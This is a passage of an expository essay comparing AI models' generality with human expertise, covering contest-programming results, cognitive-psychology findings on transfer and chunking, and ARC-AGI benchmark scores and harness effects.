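Competitive programming allows fairly direct comparisons because hidden tests score every answer. The main contest for high-school students is the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), which has six problems worth 100 points each and allows 50 submissions per problem.

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares OpenAI's general reasoning model o1 with o1-ioi, a version with extra training in programming and a harness built for a programming contest. o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem. The harness grouped programs that behaved alike on test inputs, ranked the groups and chose what to submit. OpenAI then tested o3, a newer general model, without this harness. OpenAI sampled about 1,000 programs per problem from o3 and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to generate.

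| System | Rating on the contest site Codeforces | IOI 2024 score (gold: about 360) |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | not tested |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | not tested |
| o1-ioi with its full harness | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 395.64 |

Specialization clearly improved o1, but o3, the next general model, did even better. During training, o3 learned to write a slow, simple program to check the answers of a faster one, and this checking replaced part of the hand-built harness. The comparison is not a clean test of breadth against depth, because o3 was newer and had much more training. OpenAI also ran o3 on the IOI problems only after the contest, whereas o1-ioi, the specialized version of o1, competed live.

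A general model can also use a specialized harness. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 IOI problems with gpt-oss-120b, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. The team achieved this by improving how the system generated, grouped and selected answers.

The most detailed comparison is by Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*. They trained programming versions, marked "CC", of a small and a large NVIDIA model. The table shows each model's results with one attempt per problem. ICPC is a university contest, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of contest problems.

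| Model | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano, general (3 billion weights in use) | 21.7% | 16.9% | 17.6% |
| Nano-CC, specialized | 48.5% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| Ultra, general (55 billion in use) | 45.5% | 54.0% | 72.6% |
| Ultra-CC, specialized | 50.7% | 57.4% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, general | 55.3% | 65.8% | 69.5% |
| GLM-5.2, general | 66.0% | 65.7% | 83.8% |

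The small specialist beat its much larger general relative on the IOI problems and came close on the other two tests. GLM-5.2, a general model from another developer, beat all four NVIDIA models on every test. Most of the specialists' skill also came from a general model. Training on 1.2 million worked solutions by DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised Nano-CC's IOI score from 21.7% to 46.7%. Reinforcement learning on programming problems then added less than two points. When Ficek and colleagues tried reinforcement learning without the worked solutions, the score reached only 24.9%. They tested only programming, so their results don't show what the specialists lost in other subjects.

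In August 2026, Ficek and colleagues entered a version of Ultra-CC, this time trained on solutions by GLM-5.2, in an unofficial live run at the IOI. It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. The system had the same time limits as the contestants and no internet access, but it ran on up to 760 of NVIDIA's latest chips and could write 1,800 programs per problem before choosing its 50 submissions.

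The harness probably contributed more to this result than the specialized training. On the 2025 problems, training raised Ultra's score from about 273 points to 304. Repeated attempts, with scores from earlier submissions as feedback, raised it to 502. Ficek and colleagues did not run a general model in the same harness in 2026, so GLM-5.2 might have done even better.

AI performance in olympiad mathematics has improved just as quickly. Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 of 42 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 a language model from the Chinese company RedNote achieved the first perfect score by an AI (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). These scores are weaker evidence about breadth because a language model can be given heavy extra training in mathematics before it competes. OpenAI's result on distances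 between points in a plane is more relevant because the model had no special training for mathematics.

### When a specialist still wins

A specialist can be much cheaper to run. Nano-CC uses about one eighteenth as many weights for each token as the general Ultra model and gets similar results in programming contests. A company with millions of similar programming problems could save a lot of money by using a specialist. For a few hundred problems, it would make little sense to generate 1.2 million worked solutions and train on them three times, as Ficek and colleagues did on 64 chips.

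Speed can matter more than the quality of each answer. For the live contest, Ficek and colleagues stored Ultra-CC's weights less precisely and changed how it generated text. Its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems fell from 59.4% to 52.8%, but it produced text 3.7 times as fast, which left time for many more attempts. Even at that speed, an attempt of typical length, about 84,000 tokens, takes nearly two minutes of one chip's time. Stockfish, a chess program, can search 60 billion positions in two minutes on the fastest machines.

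Specialized systems also have an advantage when a task requires experience that ordinary text doesn't provide. AlphaZero needed tens of millions of games, and AlphaFold needed laboratory measurements of proteins. A general model could in principle train on either, but its developers would have to pay for the practice or the data, and the extra training might weaken other skills.

A specialist that is only an adapted general model may not keep its advantage. OpenAI published o3's scores within a few months of o1-ioi's contest, and o3 was already far ahead. Stockfish and AlphaFold are less at risk because much of their strength comes from designs suited to their particular problems.

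A general-purpose model with access to a computer can also use specialized programs. If a user asks for the best move in a chess position, the model can run Stockfish and report the result, so the combined system has the model's breadth and Stockfish's depth in chess. This works only if the model identifies when it needs such a program, which the models in Mineault and colleagues' chess experiment often failed to do.

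## Why people are broad and shallow

People can do many things with little practice because they are born ready to learn certain things, reuse what they know and copy methods that others worked out long ago. But getting very good at any one thing takes years, and people who take up accounting have less time left to practice cooking, though they don't usually get worse at it. Training a language model in mathematics, by contrast, can weaken its other skills.

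### What babies already know

In 1992, the psychologist Karen Wynn showed five-month-old babies a doll, hid it behind a screen and then put a second doll behind the screen while they watched. When the screen dropped, the babies looked longer if there was one doll than if there were two. Babies tend to look longer at things they don't expect, so Wynn concluded that they had kept track of both hidden dolls. Other babies saw a hand take away one of two hidden dolls. They looked longer when two dolls remained, so a preference for single dolls can't explain the result.

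Some psychologists think the babies were reacting to how familiar each scene was. The effect is also modest, averaging about a third of a standard deviation across 12 similar studies that Christodoulou, Lac and Moore pooled in 2017.

Babies also treat people differently from objects. In a 1998 experiment by Amanda Woodward, nine-month-olds watched a hand reach for one of two toys until they lost interest. Woodward then swapped the toys. The babies looked longer when the hand followed its old path to the other toy than when it took a new path to the same toy, which suggests they had noticed which toy the person wanted. Babies who saw a rod instead of a hand didn't show this pattern.

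Orzel's *Resistance to Science and Overthinking* quotes Paul Bloom and Deena Skolnick Weisberg, who describe such early knowledge as a "naïve physics" and a "naïve psychology". A child who has both can make some sense of almost any new room, toy or stranger. But Bloom and Weisberg consider this knowledge the main source of people's resistance to scientific ideas. A child who knows that unsupported things fall down, for example, has trouble believing that people live on the other side of a round Earth. The early knowledge that makes people broad can therefore make deeper understanding harder.

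### Language and inherited methods

Babies can keep track of two or three objects, but remembering larger numbers exactly seems to require words. In 2008, Michael Frank and colleagues tested the Pirahã, an Amazonian people whose language has no words for exact numbers. Pirahã adults could match a row of up to ten objects with an equal row of their own while they could see the first row. They made more mistakes when they had to remember how many objects there had been. Frank and colleagues concluded that number words are a mental technology for storing and comparing quantities. An English-speaking child gets this technology by learning to count and doesn't have to invent it.

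Children also get much further when they learn from one another. Lewis Dean and colleagues showed this in 2012 with a three-stage puzzle box that gave a better reward at each stage. After more than 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage. In five of eight groups of three- and four-year-olds, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. The children explained the box to each other, copied successful moves and gave away some of their rewards, and those who received more help got further. The comparison slightly favors the children, who are more used to boxes and toys made by people, but the chimpanzees had 12 times as long.

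Copying lets a person do something without knowing why it works. An adult can bake bread, take antibiotics and use a spreadsheet after a few minutes of instruction, although each took many people years to develop. Copying is an efficient way to become broad, but it usually leaves the person with only a beginner's understanding.

### What sharing saves and what it costs

People would still learn slowly if each new task required new mental representations, the brain's internal codes for things like colors, shapes and quantities. Evidence suggests that people reuse the ones they have. In 1993, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues asked people to press one key for odd digits and another for even ones. The size of the number didn't matter for the task, but people responded faster to small numbers with the left hand and to large numbers with the right. Judging numbers therefore seems to draw on a representation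 of space.

The psychologists Sebastian Musslick and Jonathan Cohen argue that sharing representations between tasks speeds up learning but limits how many things a person can do at once. Suppose someone sees a red square and has to name its color aloud and press a key for its shape. In a network with shared representations, one group of units encodes color, another encodes shape, and both connect to speech and the hand. Naming the color activates only the color group and the speech output. Doing both tasks at once sends "red" and "square" to both speech and the hand, so the tasks interfere. Separate groups for each task would prevent this interference, but practice at one task would no longer help with another that uses the same information.

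*Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues, 2020) treats this as a problem of maximizing reward. A correct answer earns 1 point. A learner with separate pathways can do two tasks at once and earn 2 points, while a learner with a shared pathway has to do one after the other and loses C points for the delay. The table shows a simplified case in which C is 0.4 and each pathway is useless until the learner has practiced enough, then works perfectly.

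| | One shared pathway | Two separate pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of practice needed | 200 | 400 |
| Points per round after that | 1.6 | 2 |
| Total after 1,000 rounds | 1,280 | 1,200 |
| Total after 2,000 rounds | 2,880 | 3,200 |

Sharing is better for anyone who will do the tasks for fewer than 1,200 rounds. When every round has two tasks, the cost of delay at which the two arrangements are equally good is

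C = 2 · (1 − successes with separate pathways / successes with a shared pathway)

where "successes" means the number of rounds in which the pathway works. Over 1,000 rounds, this is 2 × (1 − 600/800), or 0.5. Over 2,000 rounds it falls to 0.22, because the early lead matters less. A person who will do thousands of different tasks, most of them only a few times, should therefore mostly share.

Sagiv and colleagues modeled a learner that had smooth learning curves and had to estimate its own rate of progress. Across a wide range of settings, it chose shared representations even though separate ones would eventually have earned more. They assumed rather than derived that sharing speeds up learning, but experiments with artificial networks support the assumption. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) found the same trade-off in deep networks that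 learn more complex tasks. A larger brain might not help much. In earlier work that Sagiv and colleagues cite, even modest overlap between tasks sharply limited how many a network could do at once, almost regardless of its size.

The account explains why people can talk while walking but can't do two sums in their heads at the same time. It also fits a 1972 experiment by Allport, Antonis and Reynolds, in which competent pianists played unfamiliar music from a score while repeating recorded speech aloud. Practice can apparently separate pathways, too. Kelly Garner and Paul Dux scanned 100 people's brains in 2015, before and after training. Among those who practiced two tasks together, the ones who improved most were those whose patterns of brain activity for the two tasks had diverged most.

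Shared representations are probably not the only limit. *The State-of-the-art of Research into Human Multitasking* (Johannsen, Müller and colleagues, 2021) describes two older explanations, that some stage of thinking can handle only one task at a time, or that all tasks draw on a limited pool of resources. In the experiment in *Fast cars, slow words*, people talked while using a driving simulator. They spoke less and in shorter stretches when the driving was hard. This fits the limited-pool explanation better, because steering and speaking seem to have little in common.

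Whatever the cause, the limit affects people more than it affects AI models. A company can run a second copy of a model to do two tasks at once, but a person has only one brain.

### Chunks and years of practice

Working memory, which holds the information someone is using at the moment, is also limited to a handful of items. *Time-Based Binding as a Solution to and a Limitation for Flexible Cognition* describes theories that this limit is useful. Someone who knows that all bees are insects and all bumblebees are bees has to use these facts in the right order. If everything were active at once, she might conclude that all insects are bumblebees. Still, a small working memory makes it hard to reason about anything with many parts.

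Experts get around the limit by making each item bigger. *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) tested a chess master, a strong amateur ("Class A") and a beginner. Each player looked at a position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it on an empty board. Some positions came from real games, while the control positions had the same pieces scattered at random. The table shows roughly how many pieces each player placed correctly on the first try. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) estimated the random-board figures from the original graph.

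| Player | Real middle game (24–26 pieces) | Real endgame (12–15 pieces) | Random middle game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| Class A player | 8 | 7 | 2.5 |
| Beginner | 4 | 4 | 3 |

If the master simply had a better memory, he would also have done better on the random boards. Chase and Simon proposed that he recognized familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, and remembered each group as one item. A master who can hold about five chunks of four or five pieces each can remember 20 pieces or more. The players' timing supports this, because they put down several related pieces in quick succession, then paused for two seconds or more before the next group.

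In a further test, the master recognized four of nine positions. He placed 83% of the pieces correctly in those and 79% in the others, so he wasn't just remembering whole games.

Chase and Simon tested only three players, and later research has corrected their result for random boards. Gobet and Simon reviewed 13 experiments with random boards and found that the strongest group recalled more than the weakest in all but Chase and Simon's. The advantage was small. An extra 400 rating points went with about one more piece recalled on a random board and about five more on a real one. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, found a similar pattern in fields such as music and programming. The correlation between expertise and memory for random material was 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for unpublished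 studies. This still fits the theory, because a few familiar chunks will turn up by chance even on a random board, and an expert knows more of them.

By one common estimate, a chess master knows about 50,000 chunks, which take a long time to learn. Gobet and Simon cite an estimate that reaching a high level takes 10,000 hours, or about ten years, of intense practice and study. But in a 2007 study of Argentine players by Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli, the fastest reached master level after about 3,000 hours and the slowest after more than 23,000.

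If mastering a field takes 10,000 hours, someone who practiced eight hours a day, every day, for 50 years could master about 14 fields. People have jobs, families and a need for rest, so most master one or two.

### How little training transfers

This would matter less if expertise in one field made people better at others. Psychologists distinguish near transfer, where training helps with a similar task, from far transfer, where it helps with an only loosely related one. In *Cognitive training*, Gobet and Sala give studying algebra to get better at geometry as an example of near transfer, and studying it to get better at Chinese as an example of far transfer.

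Working-memory training is a good test because many skills depend on working memory. If exercises could enlarge it, people might improve at reasoning, reading and much else. In *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, Sala, Aksayli and colleagues combined the results of many meta-analyses, which themselves combine individual experiments. They measured how much more the trained group improved than the control group, in standard deviations.

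| Tested on | All studies, uncorrected | Active control groups only, corrected for publication bias |
|---|---|---|
| Other memory tasks (near transfer) | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Reasoning, language, speed and other distant skills (far transfer) | 0.12 | 0.01 |

After memory training, the average person would beat about 58% of untrained people at similar memory tasks, but only 50.4% at distant ones. These figures account for publication bias, which arises because journals are more likely to print positive results. They also take into account active control groups, whose members do some other demanding activity and so also have reason to expect an improvement. Adding video games, music, chess and exercise games brought the analysis to 21,968 participants and didn't change the conclusion. In Sala and Gobet's *Working memory training in typically developing children*, gains on memory tasks were proportional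 to how closely the test resembled the training.

Experts show the same pattern after years of practice. *Mathematical expertise* (Meier, Gross and colleagues, 2023) compared 115 experts in mathematics with 109 people of similar age, gender and education. The experts were more creative in mathematics but no more creative in general.

Gobet and Sala conclude that far transfer doesn't exist, which goes further than the evidence. *Near and far transfer*, a reanalysis of their data on music lessons, argues that Gobet and Sala excluded near-transfer results unevenly, and finds a significant benefit. The evidence on chess is thin, since only three samples had active controls. Most of the programs were also short compared with school. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ scores by one to five points. This may be near transfer, since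 schools teach vocabulary, arithmetic and test-taking, but it shows that broad training over a long period can have broad effects.

Sala and colleagues argue that weak transfer is compatible with the general factor in human test scores, the tendency of people who are good at one mental task to be good at others. Some people learn faster than others in every field, they say, so they can excel at several without one skill having improved another.

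These results also complicate Andrew Ng's view that a typical person generalizes much further than a language model from much less practice. People adapt quickly to a new kitchen or card game, but these resemble ones they already know. Nobody has shown that a few weeks of chess make a person better at algebra, whereas one small language model improved at mathematics after training on logic puzzles.

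### Overestimated understanding

People often don't notice how shallow their knowledge is. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on how well people think they understand everyday devices. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items and rated their understanding again. Finally, they answered a question that required knowing how the device worked, read an expert's explanation, and gave further ratings.

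The ratings fell after people tried to explain the devices, a result that Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated their understanding less for facts, such as the names of capital cities, and for procedures, such as cooking pasta. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may overestimate their understanding of devices partly because they confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts work together. For example, someone who can close a zipper may feel that she knows how it works.

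Simply rating something a second time can lower the rating. To measure this effect, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues had some people copy out a description of a room instead of explaining anything (*Broad effects of shallow understanding*, 2023).

| Task between the two ratings | First rating | Second rating | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining the device in question | 3.47 | 3.11 | 0.36 |
| Explaining a different device | 3.47 | 3.03 | 0.44 |
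| Copying a description of a room | 3.56 | 3.37 | 0.19 |

About half the drop therefore had nothing to do with explaining, and the rest was small on a seven-point scale. People also weren't wildly overconfident at the start, since they rated themselves near the middle of the scale. The second row is hard to reconcile with the usual interpretation. If explaining a zipper only revealed gaps in someone's knowledge of zippers, it shouldn't make her less sure about helicopters. Meyers and colleagues suggest that a failed explanation makes people doubt their knowledge in general.

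The illusion removes a reason for people to deepen their knowledge, though it doesn't make that knowledge shallower. For most devices this does no harm, because someone else knows how to repair them.

### One person and a whole society

Meyers and colleagues also mention that the illusion may arise because people mistake access to knowledge for knowledge of their own. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, describes ordinary people's explanations as coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, and suggests that scientists may not be so different. In his view, science succeeds because scientists learn to use what other people understand.

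The designer Thomas Thwaites showed how much an ordinary object depends on other people's knowledge when he tried to build a cheap electric toaster from raw materials. He spent nine months and more than £1,000 mining ore, smelting metal and making plastic, and the toaster lasted about five seconds when he plugged it in.

A society can be much broader than any one person in it. Imagine a village of 100 adults and 100 trades, where each adult is an expert at a different trade and a beginner at the other 99. Each villager can do all 100 trades by a beginner's standard but only one by an expert's, while the village can do all 100 by either standard.

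Many claims about human generality describe what people can do collectively, not what one person can do. People can perform heart surgery, design aircraft and prove theorems, but hardly anyone can do even two of these. Hassabis cited the invention of chess as evidence of how general the human brain is, but many people contributed to it. The game developed from older Indian and Persian ones, and its rules changed over about a thousand years.

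The same ambiguity affects definitions of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues use a single well-educated adult as the standard. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's highest level covers every human cognitive task, and no individual could do all of those at an expert standard. OpenAI's definition in effect compares a machine with the thousands of different specialists who do economically valuable work. A language model can know about more subjects than any one person and still fall short of the specialists in each.

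### Where people are deep

The strongest objection to calling people shallow is that most adults are extremely good at seeing, moving and dealing with other people. In 1996, Simon Thorpe and colleagues showed people unfamiliar photographs for 20 milliseconds each and asked whether there was an animal in them. They were right about 94% of the time. Rob Jenkins and colleagues estimated in 2018 that a typical person can recognize about 5,000 faces. In conversation, the usual gap between speakers is about 200 milliseconds, but preparing a single word takes at least 600, so people must start planning a reply while they are still listening.

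Grading people against each other hides this kind of depth. The average adult is at the 50th percentile for both walking and chess, but she is close to the best human performance at ordinary walking and far from it at chess. The jaggedness index also measures against the average person, so it misses this depth too.

Evolution is part of the explanation, as the roboticist Hans Moravec argued, but practice matters too. A ten-year-old who has been awake for 14 hours a day has spent about 50,000 hours looking at things, five times the estimate for mastering chess. If most adults are weak chess players because they have practiced so little, they should be experts at seeing because they have practiced it so much. "Shallow" therefore fairly describes most people's ability in skills that only some people practice, such as accounting, chess and surgery, but not in skills that nearly everyone uses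 all day.

Even these everyday skills are uneven. People recognize a friend's face from almost any angle, but on a standard test where they judge whether two photographs of strangers show the same person, they get only about 81% right. They are worse at spotting lies. In 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined studies with more than 24,000 participants and found an average accuracy of 54%, where guessing would give 50%. People listen to others all their lives, but they seldom find out for certain who lied to them, so they get little of the clear feedback that AlphaZero got at the end of every game.

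## Learning an unfamiliar task from little experience

A person can usually play a new board game passably after one evening, even though years of chess may not help anyone with algebra. Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence as learning efficiency centers on this ability to learn a new task from little experience.

### Why Chollet discounts skill bought with data

In simplified form, Chollet's formula gives each task a value of

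skill reached × generalization difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

and averages these values over a range of tasks. Generalization difficulty is how far the task departs from what the system met in training. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a card game that is equally new to both. Each starts with 20 units of relevant knowledge, but one needs 30 units of experience and the other needs 480. The denominators are 50 and 500, so the first system is ten times as intelligent by this measure, even though a match between them would be close. Chollet's units come from the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute the exact value, as with Legg and Hutter's formula.

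Chollet's measure divides by experience because developers can raise a program's skill by giving it more experience. With enough recorded games, a program could play well by finding the most similar position on record and copying the move that worked, but it could not do this in a game without such a record. Chollet's own example is OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of about 45,000 years of practice. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players well below champion level needed only days to find reliable ways to win.

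### The words a child hears

Language models can learn from far more words than a child hears. By common estimates, a child hears 2 to 7 million words a year, or at most about 90 million by the age of 13. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is very roughly 27 trillion words, or some 300,000 times the upper estimate for a child.

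The comparison overstates the child's advantage in some ways. Qwen3's text covers 119 languages, along with law, medicine and programming, and no 13-year-old knows all that. Children also see and touch the things people talk about. LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as a large language model gets from text. But children who are blind from birth learn to talk from a similar number of words, so vision can't account for most of the difference.

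Models may also need less text than developers give them. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers compete to train language models on no more than 100 million words. The best entry in 2023 scored slightly higher on a grammar test than a model trained on trillions of words, though the entry went over its text many times. Models seem to need far less data to learn grammar than to learn about the world.

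### From puzzles to games without instructions

Chollet published a test called ARC, now ARC-AGI-1, together with his definition. Each puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after some change, such as filling in every enclosed area. The test-taker has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet later co-founded, made ARC-AGI-2, with harder puzzles of the same kind.

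The best models now score close to 100% on these two tests. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first and 95.8% on the second. Progress was just as fast in the foundation's annual contest, where programs must run offline on limited hardware. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), that year's best entry scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, at $0.20 per puzzle. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that the next winner scored 91.25%, and that a network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. GPT-3 was over 2,000 times larger. If such a small network can solve a third of the puzzles, a moderate score on them is poor evidence of general ability.

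ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small turn-based games, each with several levels. The player sees a grid and a list of available actions, with no explanation of what the actions do or how to win. In one game, one action rotates a bucket and another pours paint from it. The player has to find this out by trying things, work out that the aim is to copy a small picture in the corner, and then plan a sequence of rotations and pours. Later levels add new rules, so the player must revise what they have learned while keeping the parts that still apply.

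ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the designers tested the games on 458 members of the public in 90-minute sessions at a test center in San Francisco. Participants had one attempt at each game and got the same information as the models. The designers dropped or revised any game that proved too hard, and kept only games that at least two people had beaten.

ARC Prize describes the test as 100% solvable by humans, but a typical person would fail more of the 25 public games than they solved. People finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of 14 finished the hardest.

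### What the efficiency score measures

Finishing a level is not enough for a high score, because a program could press buttons at random until something worked. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Thinking between actions does not lower the score, so the score measures how much experience of the game the player needed. Later levels count for more.

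At launch, "human actions" meant the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. In April, ARC Prize changed it to the median among players who completed the level, partly because one lucky early choice could set a baseline that nobody else could match. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that a very good result on one level can make up for a slightly poor result on another. Together, the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point, so results from before and after April are comparable.

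The median baseline is still stricter than it sounds because it excludes everyone who got stuck. On the last level of the hardest public game, it is the midpoint of just two people's counts. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The table gives scores from ARC Prize, The Decoder and Faisal. In the standard harness, every model gets the same simple interface and keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarizes long histories.

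| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (best at launch) | 0.37% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

(ARC Prize's list does not label the harness behind Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but the other high scores on the list come from the Provider Adapter.)

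In September, many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores came from different harnesses, and that the proper comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%. The ranking of models also depends on the harness, as GPT-6.2 Astra is ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with the adapter but well behind without it.

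Early on, the models mostly failed to turn their observations into a theory of the game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings from the spring. In the bucket game, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified the rotation by its fourth move and the paint by its sixth, but it never combined them into a plan and scored zero. In another game, it finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly treating a click as a way to teleport its character. The mistake did not matter on that level, but it ruined the model's attempt at the second. Both models also repeatedly mistook unfamiliar games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Frogger.

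GPT-6 Astra did much better at this step. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model reduced each game to a compact shorthand. One of its plans reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each pair is the color of a moving part. Claude Opus 5 had already used similar algebraic notation in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

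In an adapter run that scored 98.6%, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that models would still need more actions than people even after they could win. It now thinks that a leading model generally plays about as efficiently as a person once it has the rules right.

The denominator in Chollet's formula, though, includes prior knowledge as well as experience, and the number of actions measures only experience within the game. The designers tried to equalize prior knowledge by building the games from basic ideas that everyone has, such as objects and motion. But a model has already trained on trillions of words of text, and perhaps on many other games, which can raise its skill without making it better at learning. Outsiders don't know how much the leading models have trained on other games.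 The result shows that Astra learns these games from very little new experience, but not how much this depends on its earlier training.

### Why the harness matters so much

OpenAI investigated the problem in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol was solving open problems in mathematics but could barely play simple games. It found two causes in the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the history once it passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the older history instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

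OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that its official scores avoid provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. But ARC Prize later found the same effect in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra, and it now publishes both kinds of score.

| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
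|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better on the lowest setting with its memory intact than on the highest setting without it. One odd result in the standard column also fits OpenAI's explanation. A little private reasoning led to worse results than none, perhaps because a model that does no private reasoning has none to lose between moves.

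Chollet objects to harnesses in general. He argues that an ordinary person can play these games without a guide, so a generally intelligent machine should not need one either. This is a strong argument against a harness that contains a strategy. In one test that The Decoder describes, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on one they didn't. ARC Prize reported in the summer that Tufa Labs, which later won the 2026 contest for ARC-AGI-3, had found that hand-crafted tools made its program worse.

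Preserving a model's own reasoning is a different kind of help, because it gives the model no new information about the game. The people in San Francisco did not lose their train of thought after every move, so the adapter seems the fairer condition for comparing models with people. The standard harness is better for comparing different developers' models. Some setups also give models tools that the human testers lacked. In a third harness, Astra could run code, and it wrote a maze solver and a program to predict the movements of guards.

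### What the games cost

Astra's best run cost at least $171 per hidden game, about five times the cost of a human solution. The run cost $18,817 in total, and at most 110 of the 135 games are hidden. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 a session (about $130 in its earlier account), or about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. At the 42% success rate on the public games, that comes to about $35 per solution.

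The difference is far larger when measured by energy. ARC Prize calculates that the energy a tester's brain uses per game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. This comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets a person's energy use against a commercial price, which also has to cover chips, staff and profit. Still, a model that needs less experience than a person can need much more computation to learn from it.

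ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and it said at launch that a perfect score would not prove this. The games are small, their rules never vary by chance, and each has a fixed goal, unlike most real situations. ARC Prize's next test, due in early 2027 according to Faisal, will focus on inventing new ideas.

### Learning through notes

Like most released models, Astra ends a task with the same weights it started with, so anything it learned must be in its context or in saved files.

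An agent can learn a good deal about an unfamiliar game by experimenting and keeping notes. The agent in Frieder (2026), *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, tests its guesses about a game with short bursts of actions. It keeps files of the rules it has confirmed, the guesses it has ruled out and any scripts worth reusing. It can still read these files after its context fills up and it has to start a new one. The agent scored 75.56 on the ARC-AGI contest's public leaderboard using an open model compressed to run on a single graphics card, without training on the test games.

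One model can also use another's notes. *ARC-AGI Arcade*, by the software company Agno, reports that giving a smaller Google model a stronger player's notes raised its score from 37.33 to 96.42. This resembles giving someone a walkthrough, so it is evidence that notes can store experience, but not that the smaller model became a faster learner.

A model that keeps notes has a full record of what happened, but its underlying skill is no better than on the first day. Henry Molaison had the opposite problem after surgery in 1953 left him unable to form new memories of events. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved steadily over three days, although each day he had no memory of having done it before. Notes are good enough for facts and rules, but they are much less useful for the kind of judgment AlphaZero built up over 44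 million games, which nobody could write down.

### Why new training can erase old skills

The obvious alternative is to keep adjusting the weights, but training on something new can damage what the network already does. A network with two weights is enough to show why. Its output is

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose a model multiplies its two inputs by the weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. Its old task is to turn the input (1, 1) into 2, which it does with both weights at 1. Its new task is to turn (1, 0) into 3. The second input is now 0, so w₂ has no effect on the answer and stays at 1 during training. Training raises w₁ to 3, which solves the new task, but the old input now produces 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2.

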